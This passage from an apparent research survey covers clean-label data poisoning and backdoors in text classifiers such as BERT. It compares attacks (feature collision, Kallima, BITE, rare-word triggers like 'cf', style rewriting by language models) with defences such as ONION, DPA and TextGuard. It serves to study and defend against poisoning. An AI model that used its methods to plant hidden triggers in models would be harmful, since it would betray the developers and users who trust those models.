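The researchers got around this by blending a faint copy of the chosen image, at 30% opacity, into about 50 poisoned images. This made the poisoned images hard for the network to separate from the chosen image, and the attack worked about 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports that without the overlay, feature collision fails when the victim fine-tunes on the poisoned data. Text has no equivalent of a faint overlay. An attacker could copy some of the chosen sentence's words into the poisoned texts, but adding critical words to a positive review would soon make its label wrong.

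Frozen models do occur in practice. Goldblum and colleagues describe feature collision as well suited to cases where a developer adapts a model that someone else trained on clean data. Many developers now do this by training a small classifier on vectors from a ready-made language model. An attacker who knows which language model they use can compute the same vectors. But that language model hasn't been trained on the developer's task, so the experiments of Gan and colleagues don't show how well the attack would work in this case.

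### Closeness doesn't carry over well between models

The attacker also needs vectors like the victim's, and Gan and colleagues don't test the poison on a different kind of model.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested feature collision on images under stricter conditions. They first reproduced a setting from the original work, in which the network had already trained on the same images that it would see again with the poison added, and got a success rate of 92%. They then pre-trained on separate data, limited each pixel's change to 8 of 255 brightness levels, chose the images at random and ran 100 trials for most settings:

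| Victim network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, known to the attacker | 22.0% | 49.0% |
| Frozen, different from the attacker's | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Trained from scratch on the poisoned data | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The drop from 92% to these results has more than one cause, because several conditions changed at once. Even so, an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network loses most of the remaining success. The text experiments resemble the setting that gave 92%, since the BERT model that produced the vectors had apparently also trained on the clean part of the data.

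Zhu and colleagues explain why feature collision transfers poorly. Two networks arrange the same inputs differently, so a poison that coincides with the chosen image in one network may be some distance from it in another. Even within one network, a poison can be the chosen image's nearest neighbor and still fail, because a straight boundary can pass between the two even when they are very close.

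They propose surrounding the chosen image with several poisons instead. If its vector is a weighted average of the poisons' vectors,

h_t = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c_k h_k, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1,

then its score is the same weighted average of their scores. Any linear last layer that puts all the poisons in the target class must put the chosen image there too, however far away the poisons are. This attack succeeded more than half the time against networks the attacker couldn't access, with 1% of the training set poisoned. In the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, a later version called *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the frozen network, though still only 8.5% when the attacker didn't.

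The word search moves each base sentence separately towards the chosen sentence. All the base sentences start among the texts of the target class, so they probably approach it from much the same side and don't surround it. A search could instead score a whole set of altered texts by how close their average comes to the chosen sentence. Each text could then stay farther away and would need fewer swaps.

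### The exact wording has to be known in advance

An attacker can know the wording of a review already on the web, but not of an email that a competitor has yet to write. With images, small differences matter a lot. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the chosen image from left to right. The closest equivalent for text would be to correct a typo or cut a clause from the chosen sentence after making the poison. A frozen BERT might give the edited sentence almost the same vector, or a rather different one if the edit touched an important word, but the published tests used only the exact wording.

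Each chosen sentence also requires a lot of computing. SST-2 texts average 19 words, so trying 60 candidates at every position in 300 base sentences would require about 340,000 runs of BERT before the first crossover.

Gan and colleagues suggest, but do not test, two ways to extend the attack to more sentences. An attacker could poison the same training data separately for each of several chosen sentences, or use the word search to move a new test sentence close to one that the poison already covers. The second approach gives up the attack's main advantage, which is that the attacker does not have to edit the text the model is supposed to misread.

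## Can readers or software find the poisoned texts?

Readers mostly accept the labels of texts poisoned by searched word substitutions, but the studies are small and inconclusive. Software can reduce the success rate of Gupta and Krishna's backdoor on SST-2 to close to the ordinary error rate, but this lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points. It removes or dilutes the trigger without finding the altered texts. Gan and colleagues' attack has no trigger, and it still succeeded in at least 76% of attempts against every defence they tried.

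### Do the labels stay correct?

Poisoning is clean-label only if a reader would still give each altered text its label. Gan and colleagues asked three annotators to check the labels of randomly chosen texts from poisoned training sets. For comparison, they included training sets from two label-flipping attacks. The annotators judged these shares of the labels correct:

| Attack | SST-2 | OLID | AG's News |
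|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Label flipping, rare-word trigger | 76% | 80% | 71% |
| Label flipping, fixed sentence structure as trigger | 90% | 93% | 83% |

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem because the annotators probably saw very few poisoned texts. The paper attributes the scores partly to the small number of poisoned texts, an explanation that makes sense only if the sample also included clean texts. The 76% for the rare-word attack also suggests a mixed sample, since nearly every label would have been wrong in a sample of only label-flipped texts. With 40 poisoned texts among about 6,960, a random sample of 300 would contain about two.

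The annotators also had only to approve or reject a label. In a study by Zang and colleagues, people who chose the labels themselves gave only 90% of unaltered SST-2 texts their original label.

Chen and colleagues ran a better-designed comparison for Kallima, though only on SST-2. For each trigger, five people labelled 60 texts: 20 that Kallima had reworded, the same 20 with the trigger but no rewording, and 20 with flipped labels. The reworded texts matched their labels about as often as those with only the trigger, so the trigger seems to cause most of the mismatches. But with 20 texts in each group, each text is worth five percentage points, and the study could easily have missed a moderate drop caused by the rewording.

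Gupta and Krishna do not report asking people to check the poisoned texts. They used BERT-ATTACK, which made sentence pairs much harder for people to label correctly in its developers' tests. If the MNLI poison was similar, a fair share of it had the wrong label, and some of the attack's strength on MNLI may come from accidental label flipping.

### What a correct label can hide

A topic or sentiment label describes only one property of a text, so word substitutions can change a text's facts without changing its label. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples from AG's News, the original text is a warning that conditions in "developing" nations could slow the spread of digital television. The altered text has "developed" instead. Both versions are World news, but they place the problem in different groups of countries. In another example, the location in a crime report changes from Montclair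 to Bloomfield, and "two weeks since" becomes "two days previous".

Some of the substitutions in Chen and colleagues' examples change the tone. A review recommends a film to "teens and young adults", and the search replaces "teens" with "childish". The altered news text about cot death links "genetic mutants" with "sleep death". In *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, a remark about charismatic actors becomes one about "female actors", which narrows the claim but keeps the sentiment.

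An annotator choosing between "positive" and "negative" has no reason to object to these changes. The changes also matter to anyone who reuses the data for another purpose, such as extracting facts from news, because a text can be false even if its topic label is correct.

Kallima and the attack by Gan and colleagues both leave the unaltered originals in the training set, so a developer may be able to find the poisoned texts more simply by searching for pairs that share a label and differ in only a few words. Neither Gan and colleagues nor Gupta and Krishna tested this defence. An attacker could evade it by rewording texts that the developer doesn't have.

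### Can readers pick out the altered texts?

Gan and colleagues also mixed 40 poisoned texts with 160 clean ones and asked three annotators which texts a machine had written. They report the result as a macro F1 score. The F1 score for a class combines precision P, the share of the annotator's picks that are right, with recall R, the share of the class that the annotator finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

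Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, here "machine" and "human". If an annotator marks exactly 40 texts as machine-written and h of them are poisoned, the macro F1 is (5h + 120)/320. Marking 40 texts at random would catch eight poisoned texts on average, which gives a score of 50%. The table gives the published scores, with the equivalent number of poisoned texts caught in brackets.

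| Attack | SST-2 | OLID | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | 56.7% (12 of 40) | 50.9% (9 of 40) | 68.3% (20 of 40) |
| Fixed sentence structure | 65.3% (18) | 68.1% (20) | 74.4% (24) |
| Rare word | 81.2% (28) | 86.7% (31) | 83.3% (29) |

The annotators did hardly better than chance on tweets, but on news they did as well as someone who finds half of the poisoned texts, perhaps because replacing "broadcast conference" with "transmission meeting" stands out in professional prose.

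Half would still be of little use in practice, because poison makes up only about 0.3% of the AG's News training set. The annotator in this example also marks 20 of the 160 clean texts, or 12.5%. With the same skill, an annotator checking the whole training set would find about 160 poisoned texts and wrongly mark about 13,500 clean ones.

### Searching the training set by software

Perplexity doesn't separate Gan and colleagues' poisoned texts from clean ones. On SST-2, average perplexity was 213 for poisoned texts and 235 for clean ones. On OLID it was 379 against 1,226, because ordinary tweets are far more irregular than the texts the search produces. The poisoned texts were less fluent only on AG's News, at 245 against 188. A grammar checker did no better. It found about as many errors in poisoned texts as in clean ones on SST-2 and OLID, and fewer in the poisoned texts on AG's News.

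Gupta and Krishna's poison contains a meaningless "cf", which should raise perplexity. They ranked the SST-2 training texts by perplexity and found only three poisoned texts among the top 100. To find 80% of the poison, a developer would have had to read about 20,000 texts, a third of the training set, compared with about 48,000 in random order. The ranking therefore helps, but too little to be practical. Many SST-2 texts are sentence fragments, which probably have high perplexity even without a trigger. When the trigger was a random number in parentheses, such as "(42)", the developer would have had to read 35,000 to 40,000 texts.

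Another approach is to look for texts whose labels the trained model gives a low probability. In *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, Tang and colleagues ranked the training texts by this probability and inspected the lowest 1%. They found 2.8% of the altered texts on SST-2, 1.6% on IMDB and 0.3% on SNLI. Picking 1% of the training texts at random would have found 1% of the altered texts.

They suggest that the filter fails because the model has memorised the trigger, so it is already confident about the poisoned texts when the developer checks for them.

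A classifier trained only on a small trusted set would be better at finding the poisoned texts because, like the clean surrogate in the search, it should often give their labels a low probability. The developer's annotators would then find that the label is right and have to decide whether an odd synonym or a stray "cf" is reason enough to remove the text. Tang and colleagues didn't test this version of the filter.

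### Rare synonyms as a warning sign

The substitutes chosen by a search are typically much rarer than the words they replace. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in four attacks, including the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. In the genetic search on SST-2, a typical replaced word occurred about 80 times in the training set and a typical substitute about seven times. Random synonym swaps produced an even larger gap, so rarity is a sign of synonym swapping in general, not of a search.

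Their detector replaces each rare word in a text with its most common synonym or near neighbour. If the classifier's confidence falls by more than a set amount, the detector flags the text. In one example, an attack had changed "smart" and "sweet" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and RoBERTa classified the text as negative. The detector restored the original words, and RoBERTa's prediction returned to 99.9% positive.

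The detector caught 81.5% of IMDB reviews altered by the genetic search and flagged 9.3% of unaltered ones. On SST-2, it caught 57.0% and flagged 11.4%. These tests used inputs to a finished model, in balanced samples of altered and unaltered text. A poisoned training set is far less balanced. With 600 poisoned texts among some 60,000 clean ones, a detector with the SST-2 rates would flag about 340 poisoned texts and 6,900 clean ones.

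The detector also needs a classifier that still misclassifies the altered texts, so it would not work with a model trained on the poisoned texts. The same holds for *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which uses gradients to measure how strongly each word influences the classifier's answer. When it flags a text, it replaces the most influential words with common synonyms. It too was designed for inputs to a finished model. An attacker could avoid rare words, though Mozes and colleagues found in preliminary tests that allowing only equally common substitutes made the attacks much weaker.

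### Defences against the searched backdoor

Gupta and Krishna tested the widest range of defences against searched clean-label poison. They first added enough poison for the attack to succeed almost every time without a defence. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy.

| Defence | SST-2 | MNLI | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 95.3% | 100% / 84.3% | 99.9% / 99.4% |
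| Replace half the words at random | 55.6% / 82.8% | 54.1% / 58.9% | 60.1% / 94.6% |
| ONION | 31.2% / 57.9% | 19.7% / 59.1% | 23.1% / 66.4% |
| Back-translate test texts | 41.6% / 87.1% | 22.3% / 81.3% | 28.4% / 95.1% |
| Back-translate training and test texts | 35.8% / 89.9% | 11.4% / 83.2% | 24.6% / 96.0% |
| Vote of 10 nearest neighbours | 21.4% / 88.7% | 24.4% / 46.4% | 20.1% / 96.3% |
| DPA, few models | 77.1% / 93.5% | 52.7% / 82.3% | 62.5% / 96.9% |
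| DPA, many models | 16.9% / 87.9% | 10.7% / 78.3% | 12.6% / 95.9% |
| S-DPA, few models | 83.7% / 94.3% | 81.2% / 83.8% | 67.4% / 97.9% |
| S-DPA, many models | 13.3% / 88.1% | 10.4% / 79.6% | 11.3% / 96.2% |

"Few" means five models on SST-2 and Enron and two on MNLI. "Many" means 100 on SST-2 and Enron and 20 on MNLI.

Random replacement, the baseline, removes a one-word trigger about 55% of the time, so another defence is worth using only if it does clearly better.

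ONION removes words that make a text less fluent. For each word it computes

suspicion = perplexity of the text − perplexity without the word

and deletes the word if the value is high. This should catch "cf", but it also deletes unusual words that carry the meaning. With an accuracy of 57.9% on a two-class task, the classifier is close to guessing, so the low success rate has little value.

Gupta and Krishna point out that earlier tests of ONION used triggers of several tokens, which break if any one token is deleted. Trigger length can't be the whole explanation, because *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested ONION on SST-2 against a single rare word in correctly labeled texts, and ONION left the attack with a 25.4% success rate and the classifier with 87.3% accuracy. The setting for how many words ONION deletes probably matters more than trigger length.

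Back-translation, here into French and back, tends to drop or change a meaningless string. Translating the training texts as well as the test texts works better, because the model then learns from texts that mostly lack the trigger and are worded like the translated test texts. The method is a poor choice if back-translation is itself the trigger, as in one version of Kallima, because a developer who translated only the test texts might add the trigger to every one of them.

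The nearest-neighbour defence classifies a text by the labels of the training texts with the most similar sentence vectors. A trigger such as "cf" barely changes a sentence vector, so a negative review containing it still has mostly negative neighbours. Correctly labelled poison also does little harm, since a reworded positive review still contributes the correct label. But on MNLI, accuracy fell to 46.4% because the vectors capture the topic of a sentence pair but not whether one sentence follows from the other.

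### Voting among models trained on separate data

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) comes from image research. The developer splits the training set into k separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes the majority vote. If an attacker adds 600 poisoned texts to SST-2 and the developer trains 100 models, each model gets about six of them. Those six are still 1% of its training data, but they are apparently too few to teach BERT the trigger. With five models, each gets about 120 poisoned texts, and the attack mostly works. Using 100 models lowers accuracy from 95.3% to 87.9%, because each learns from only about 600 texts.

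Running 100 models on every input is expensive. S-DPA, Gupta and Krishna's own version, has the k models relabel the whole training set and then trains one final model on the results. If 92 of 100 models call a text positive, the final model trains towards a probability of 0.92. In symbols, it minimises

−Σᵢ Σ_c s_c(xᵢ) · log p_c(xᵢ)

where s_c is the share of models that vote for class c and p_c is the final model's probability for it. Searched poison may be especially vulnerable to this. Models that haven't learned the trigger will often misread a reworded positive review as negative, so the soft label teaches the final model that "cf" goes with negative reviews too.

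On SST-2 and MNLI, the remaining success rates are close to what an unpoisoned model of the same accuracy would produce. With S-DPA and 100 models, the SST-2 classifier gets 11.9% of ordinary reviews wrong, so ordinary errors account for nearly all of the 13.3% success rate. On MNLI, the error rate is 20.4% over three classes. If half of those errors fall on the target class, they account for 10.2 points of the 10.4% success rate. On Enron, an error rate of 3.8% leaves about seven points of the success rate unexplained, so some of the backdoor probably remains.

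Most defences did about as well against label flipping as against searched poison. With S-DPA on SST-2, for example, label flipping still succeeded 13.6% of the time and the plain clean-label attack 13.3%. The search therefore lets the attacker use fewer poisoned texts but doesn't make the backdoor harder to remove. An attacker who expected DPA could add several times as many poisoned texts, but Gupta and Krishna tested only the amount that defeats an undefended model.

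Computing time also limits the method. Training one SST-2 model took 1.5 hours, while DPA took 8.3 hours with five models and 13.2 hours with 20. The paper doesn't report a time for 100 models.

### Why an attack without a trigger is different

ONION and back-translation work by damaging the trigger in the text that the attacker submits. Gan and colleagues' attack gives them nothing to damage, because the attacker chooses an ordinary sentence and never edits it. Gan and colleagues tested three defences, and their figures match the SST-2 experiments. The third defence, syntactic paraphrase, rewrites the input in a fixed sentence structure. The final column shows a label-flipping attack with a rare-word trigger.

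| Defence | Success | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, unpoisoned | Success, rare-word attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 89.7% | 92.3% | 100% |
| ONION | 98.0% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 40.3% |
| Back-translation through German | 88.0% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 49.9% |
| Syntactic paraphrase | 76.0% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 58.3% |

ONION changes nothing. The other two defences give the model a reworded version of the chosen sentence, which has a different vector. The attack usually still works, so the new vector must often be close enough to the poison. This is the best available evidence on how much the attack depends on the sentence's exact wording, and it suggests that the attack still works after moderate edits when BERT's weights are frozen.

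Syntactic paraphrase is worse than it looks. Even an unpoisoned model misclassifies 18% of texts after they are paraphrased, so some of the 76% would happen without an attack. Paraphrasing also lowers accuracy on everything else by about ten points.

A defence that inspects the training texts has more evidence to use, because the poisoned texts lie among reviews with the opposite label. Deep k-NN, which Han and colleagues describe as a strong baseline for clean-label attacks on images, flags any example whose label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. The result would depend on the number of neighbours, because forty poisoned texts packed around one sentence are each other's neighbours and could form a majority among 50. Guaranteeing a majority of clean texts would take about 80 neighbours. Gan and colleagues didn't try this defence.

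### Defences that come with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that the classifier's answer can't change as long as the attack stays within a stated limit. For DPA, the limit is a number of poisoned texts. Each poisoned text can affect only one of the k models, so the answer is safe if the winning class's lead in votes is more than twice the number of poisoned texts.

That limit doesn't help against Gupta and Krishna's attack, since several hundred poisoned texts could in principle affect all 100 models. It could help against Gan and colleagues' 40 texts. If at least 91 of 100 clean models would classify the chosen sentence correctly, 40 poisoned texts would still leave at least 51 correct votes. But splitting that experiment's SST-2 training set 100 ways leaves only about 69 texts per model, and 100 models trained on so little data would rarely agree that well.

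Pei and colleagues split words instead of texts. TextGuard runs every word through a hash function, a fixed calculation that assigns the word to one of m groups. The same word always goes to the same group, in training and in testing. Each of m models learns from the words of one group only, with the words sorted so that their order carries no signal, and the models then vote. However many texts contain "cf", it can corrupt only one model. Ignoring ties, the answer is safe against

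(votes for the winning class − votes for the runner-up) / 2

trigger words, rounded down. A vote of six to one among seven models is safe against two.

The proof reduces accuracy, because each model receives only a fraction of every text. On HSOL, a set of toxic and ordinary posts, TextGuard with seven groups and clean-label poison could guarantee a correct answer for 64.2% of the non-toxic test texts against one trigger word, 40.0% against two and 15.3% against three. Without the guarantee, it classified 82.9% of them correctly. TextGuard can still certify far more than DPA. When an attack that also flipped labels poisoned 1% of the whole training set, TextGuard guaranteed correct answers for 39.0% of texts on SST-2 and 75.9% on AG's News, while DPA guaranteed none on either.

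For practical use, Pei and colleagues relax the method. They keep the word order, show each model the full test text, and hash only words that look like possible triggers. This gives up the proof but keeps accuracy near normal. These are the results on SST-2 with correctly labelled poison in 20% of the training texts:

| Trigger | Undefended: success / accuracy | ONION | Relaxed TextGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
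| Rare word | 99.0% / 91.6% | 25.4% / 87.3% | 12.8% / 89.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.7% / 91.3% | 100% / 90.3% | 17.5% / 90.9% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 84.4% / 90.9% | 82.9% / 90.0% | 28.1% / 90.5% |

Pei and colleagues didn't test TextGuard on searched substitutions. The reasoning behind the proof suggests that TextGuard would contain the trigger in Gupta and Krishna's attack, because "cf" still reaches only one model however the attacker rewords the rest of the text. But it would guarantee nothing about the substitutes, which differ from text to text and would soon fall into every group. For the same reason, it offers no guarantee against Gan and colleagues' attack, which relies on substitutes alone.

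Other certified methods have different limits. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to the model's upper layers, randomly edit the input and take a vote over many copies. Their guarantee covers any trigger that changes no more than a set share of the input's tokens. They address backdoors that an attacker plants during pre-training, and the developer who downloads the model then trains it further on data the attacker hasn't touched, whereas searched poison enters during that later training. Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024), in *CROWD*, also seek certified protection against backdoors in language models by smoothing the classifier.

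### Newer defences and what they assume

Two recent text defences define the attack in ways that exclude some or all searched poison. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which looks for anomalies in a model's gradients and attention, defines a poisoned text as one whose label differs from the original's, so this definition excludes clean-label poison. The method might still detect a trigger word in the input, since the trained model relies on that word whatever the labels were.

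*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a large language model to generate possible triggers, then uses those triggers to repair the poisoned model. It defines a poisoned example as a text with a trigger and the target label, even if that label is correct, so the definition would cover Gupta and Krishna's attack. Gan and colleagues' attack has no trigger for the language model to generate.

Han and colleagues' *SAGE* (2026) is designed to detect clean-label poison, but only in images. It needs a few examples that an investigator has already confirmed as poisoned and a few confirmed as clean. It compares every training image with these examples and flags those that resemble the confirmed poison. The comparison uses vectors from a network trained to place similar images close together. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every attack without a trigger, including feature collision.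 Discarding less than 2% of the training data reduced attack success to 5% or less.

The same idea could work for text. Gan and colleagues' poisoned sentences all lie close to one chosen sentence, so a developer who confirmed one poisoned example might be able to find the rest. This would require vectors that place the poisoned sentences near each other. Someone would also have to find the first example, perhaps by checking the training texts nearest to a suspicious misclassification.

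## Is searching for word swaps better than selecting or rewriting whole texts?

Published results don't show that searching is better. Instead of searching, an attacker can add the trigger to existing texts that a classifier already finds hard, or have a language model rewrite whole texts in a distinctive style. Both methods have succeeded more than 90% of the time on film reviews, and selection takes less computing than a search. But the main studies of selection and rewriting, both from 2025, didn't test a searched backdoor such as Kallima, so they don't show which method works best when the trigger, data and amount of poison are the same.

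### Finding hard texts

Kirci and Gursoy got their best average result with a rule they call Minimum, which adds the trigger to the texts whose correct class gets the lowest probability from a surrogate model. Their other two rules improved less on random choice. Above50 takes the texts nearest the decision boundary on the correct side, and Below50 takes those nearest it on the wrong side.

Minimum had the highest success rate in 24 of the 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, and random choice had the highest in eight. The table compares the two for each trigger, averaged over three datasets and three victim models. It leaves out RoBERTa because that model had failed runs.

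| Trigger | Random choice | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 67.4% | 92.4% |
| Inserted sentence | 49.4% | 77.6% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 38.6% | 56.6% |
| Biblical style | 44.0% | 52.4% |

Minimum raised the average much more when the victim was BERT (from 42.1% to 72.0%) than when it was an LSTM (from 58.1% to 61.3%), perhaps because different texts are hard for the two models.

One of the gains that Kirci and Gursoy highlight is probably not real. On HateSpeech, with an inserted sentence as the trigger, the attack's success rate against BERT rose from 0% with random selection to 100% with the Minimum rule. But the model poisoned using random selection had a clean accuracy of 86.0%, the same as in the failed RoBERTa runs, so it had probably put every text in one class. Against DistilBERT, the same trigger succeeded every time under both rules.

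Even so, an attacker can often find hard texts instead of making them. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attacker needs 138 suitable texts from SST-2 and 450 from IMDB, and Minimum made rare words a reliable trigger on both datasets when the victim was BERT. Selecting more texts means using progressively easier ones, whereas searching for word swaps can make more hard ones. Kallima does a little of both, because it keeps a text's original wording when its surrogates already misclassify the text.

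Selection also requires access to a large pool of texts. Kirci and Gursoy assume that the attacker can read the entire training set and edit any text in the target class. An attacker who can only submit a few hundred reviews has far fewer texts to choose from.

Attackers on other kinds of model have run short of suitable texts. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attack CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. An attack needed 30 suitable captions, but more than half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had fewer than that in a collection of a million captions, so they trained a generator to write more. This is only an analogy, because they needed captions whose background details fit the class rather than texts that are hard to classify.

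### BITE uses the swapped words as the trigger

Kirci and Gursoy compare Minimum with BITE, a clean-label attack that also swaps words. In Gupta and Krishna's attack, the swaps make a text harder to classify and a separate rare word is the trigger. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, make the new words themselves the trigger. (This is a different Gupta.) Their search doesn't consult a classifier. It looks for ordinary words that it can tie to the target class, and it measures the tie with

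z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

Here f is the number of training texts that contain the word, p is the share of those texts in the target class, and p₀ is the target class's share of the whole training set. Suppose that in a balanced dataset, a word occurs in 100 reviews, half of them positive, so its z is zero. If the attacker adds the word to 40 more positive reviews, p rises to 90/140 and z rises to 3.4.

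BITE builds up a list of such words one at a time:

1. A language model proposes substitutions and insertions at every position in the texts to be poisoned. The attack discards unlikely words and any change that moves the sentence's meaning too far.
2. For each possible new word, the attack calculates the highest z it could reach if every permitted change were made.
3. It picks the word with the highest value and makes all of those changes.
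4. It repeats the process with a new word until no remaining word could have a positive z. It may change or insert words equal to at most 35% of a text's length.

To use the backdoor, the attacker puts the same words into a new text. For example, "I don't like this movie" becomes "I just really don't like this film".

With 1% of the whole SST-2 training set (69 texts) poisoned, BITE succeeded 62.8% of the time against BERT. Rewriting texts to have a fixed sentence structure succeeded 30.9% of the time, and rewriting them in biblical style 17.0%. The model poisoned by BITE was no less accurate on clean texts than an unpoisoned one. However, people judged that only 78% of BITE's poisoned texts kept their original label, so some of the poison wasn't strictly clean-label.

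Kirci and Gursoy's results against BERT show how BITE compares with each trigger when Minimum chooses the texts:

| Dataset | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Fixed structure | Biblical style | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.9% | 62.0% | 95.3% | 99.0% | 76.2% |
| SST-2 | 99.5% | 74.0% | 55.3% | 30.7% | 62.4% |
| HateSpeech | 96.9% | 100% | 36.3% | 21.0% | 84.8% |

They conclude that older attacks with well-chosen texts can match or beat BITE. The best of the four triggers beat BITE on every dataset, but an attacker would have to know in advance which one to choose. On average, the four did better than BITE on IMDB and SST-2 and worse on HateSpeech.

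On the two datasets of short texts, BITE did better than both triggers that rewrite the text. The only triggers that beat BITE there were conspicuous ones, which insert stray strings such as "cf" or put a sentence in the middle of a comment. On the long IMDB reviews, the rewriting triggers did better than BITE.

### Rewriting texts in a chosen style

In 2023, You and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite film reviews in a style that served as the trigger. When the poisoned reviews equalled 1% of the SST-2 training set, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time with biblical English, which is easy to spot in a film review, and 26.1% of the time with the style of a tweet.

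*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) uses a single feature of a style instead. For the tweet style, the feature is informal language and internet slang, without hashtags. In the paper's example, the original review calls a film "routine, harmless diversion and little else", and the rewritten version calls it "a chill, low-key distraction" and adds "that's about it".

They find most of their features by having a language model describe five style features of each text from an existing attack. A second model groups similar descriptions, and the attacker picks a common one. A language model then rewrites reviews to have that feature and a positive sentiment. Because the instructions specify the sentiment, the label should be right even if the original review was negative. A word-swap search, by contrast, pushes each text away from its label.

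Seven students, all adult native English speakers, evaluated the results. They first labelled the sentiment of up to 20 texts from each attack, then rated how close rewritten texts were to their originals. Finally, they marked the texts that stood out on pages of ten poisoned and ten clean texts. You and Lowd define the attack invisibility rate as the share of poisoned texts that the students missed.

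Each cell below gives two figures, the first for an existing attack and the second for an attack that uses one of its features. The victim model is RoBERTa, with poisoned data equal to 5% of the SST-2 training set.

| Existing attack | Success rate | Poisoned texts missed | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 95.7% → 72.0% | 22.1% → 72.1% | 69.2% → 100% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 80.6% → 99.8% | 37.9% → 64.3% | 17.7% → 100% |
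| Biblical style | 99.6% → 99.7% | 36.4% → 45.0% | 86.7% → 93.3% |
| Tweet style | 95.9% → 97.3% | 54.3% → 64.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Plain paraphrase | 10.9% → 83.3% | 93.6% → 76.4% | 100% → 100% |

The students agreed with the labels of 92.9% of unaltered reviews, so nearly all the rewritten texts matched their labels at least as well as ordinary ones did. Small differences in that column mean little because there were so few texts per attack. The students had practised looking for poison and knew that every page contained some, so an annotator working through an ordinary training set would probably miss more.

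Rewriting texts into the fixed sentence structure lost so much of their original meaning that only 17.7% of their labels were right. The trigger's 80.6% success rate therefore comes largely from wrong labels. Kirci and Gursoy used the same kind of trigger without asking readers to check the labels, so wrong labels may also explain some of its success in their experiments.

You and Lowd also used the method of You and colleagues to choose the hardest texts for every attack in the table, so the table can't separate the effect of rewriting from that of selection. It does show that selection alone isn't enough. Plain paraphrases selected the same way succeeded only 10.9% of the time, presumably because they had no distinctive feature for the model to learn.

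Automatic measures of text quality often didn't match the students' judgments. ParaScore, which measures paraphrase quality, scored the inserted sentence highest, even though the students spotted it 78% of the time. Most claims about how natural word swaps are rest on automatic measures of this kind, but You and Lowd didn't test these measures on searched swaps.

### What the attacker needs to see

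Searching for word swaps and selecting texts by model confidence both need a surrogate classifier, and training one requires examples of every class. *CleanBattack* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has training data only from the target class. Someone who wants to poison positive reviews would need positive reviews but no negative ones.

CleanBattack combines synonym replacement with a trigger that Li, Xiong and their co-authors describe as "precise vectors". They report success rates 6.3% and 15.9% higher than the baseline's, and slightly higher clean accuracy. The two percentages are differences from the baseline, so they can't be compared with the success rates of other attacks.

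BITE better shows how much restricted data access weakens an attack. The full attack counts words across the entire training set. Gupta and colleagues limited it to the target-class texts that the attacker would contribute, which left no way to identify the words that were already more common in that class. Its success rate on SST-2 fell from 62.8% to 32.3%.

An attacker who can't see the victim's training data could instead use a public dataset for the same task. A language model can rewrite texts without any training data, but You and Lowd's selection step still needs a surrogate trained on the clean data.

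### Computing time

Selection runs the surrogate once per candidate text. Choosing 450 texts from the IMDB training set that Kirci and Gursoy used would take about 11,250 runs, or less than seven minutes at the speed measured for BERT-ATTACK. Making 450 hard reviews would take about two hours with BERT-ATTACK and 13 days with the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues.

The difference is much smaller on short texts. A ranked search using about 95 queries per text would need some 13,000 runs to make 138 hard SST-2 texts, while selecting them would need about 3,500. Both methods also require training the surrogate, which takes much longer than either the search or the selection.

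Rewriting doesn't require a search, but a large language model has to write every poisoned text. If the attacker then selects the hardest ones, the model must write more texts than the attack will use. The model must also rewrite each text that the attacker later wants misclassified, whereas anyone can add a trigger word such as "cf" by hand. Because of the cost, You and Lowd left GPT-4 out of one of their comparisons.

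### Why the success rates can't be ranked

All of the following attacks used the version of SST-2 with 6,920 training texts:

| Attack | How the attacker gets the texts | Poisoned texts | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kallima, rare word | Search | 346 | BERT | 98.8% |
| Kirci and Gursoy, rare words | Selection | 138 | BERT | 99.5% |
| BITE | Swaps that form the trigger | 69 | BERT | 62.8% |
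| You and colleagues, biblical style | Rewriting | 69 | RoBERTa | 92.0% |
| You and Lowd, informal language | Rewriting and selection | 346 | RoBERTa | 97.3% |

The methods can't be ranked by these figures, because the attacks differ in the amount of poison, the victim and the trigger. Even without hard texts, Kirci and Gursoy's rare words worked far better than the rare word in the Kallima experiments, so the choice of trigger and the details of training can evidently matter more than how the attacker gets hard texts.

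Gupta and Krishna's searched attack is even harder to compare. It needed roughly 300 to 600 texts, but the version of SST-2 it poisoned was almost nine times as large.

### Word swaps in the training data of a larger model

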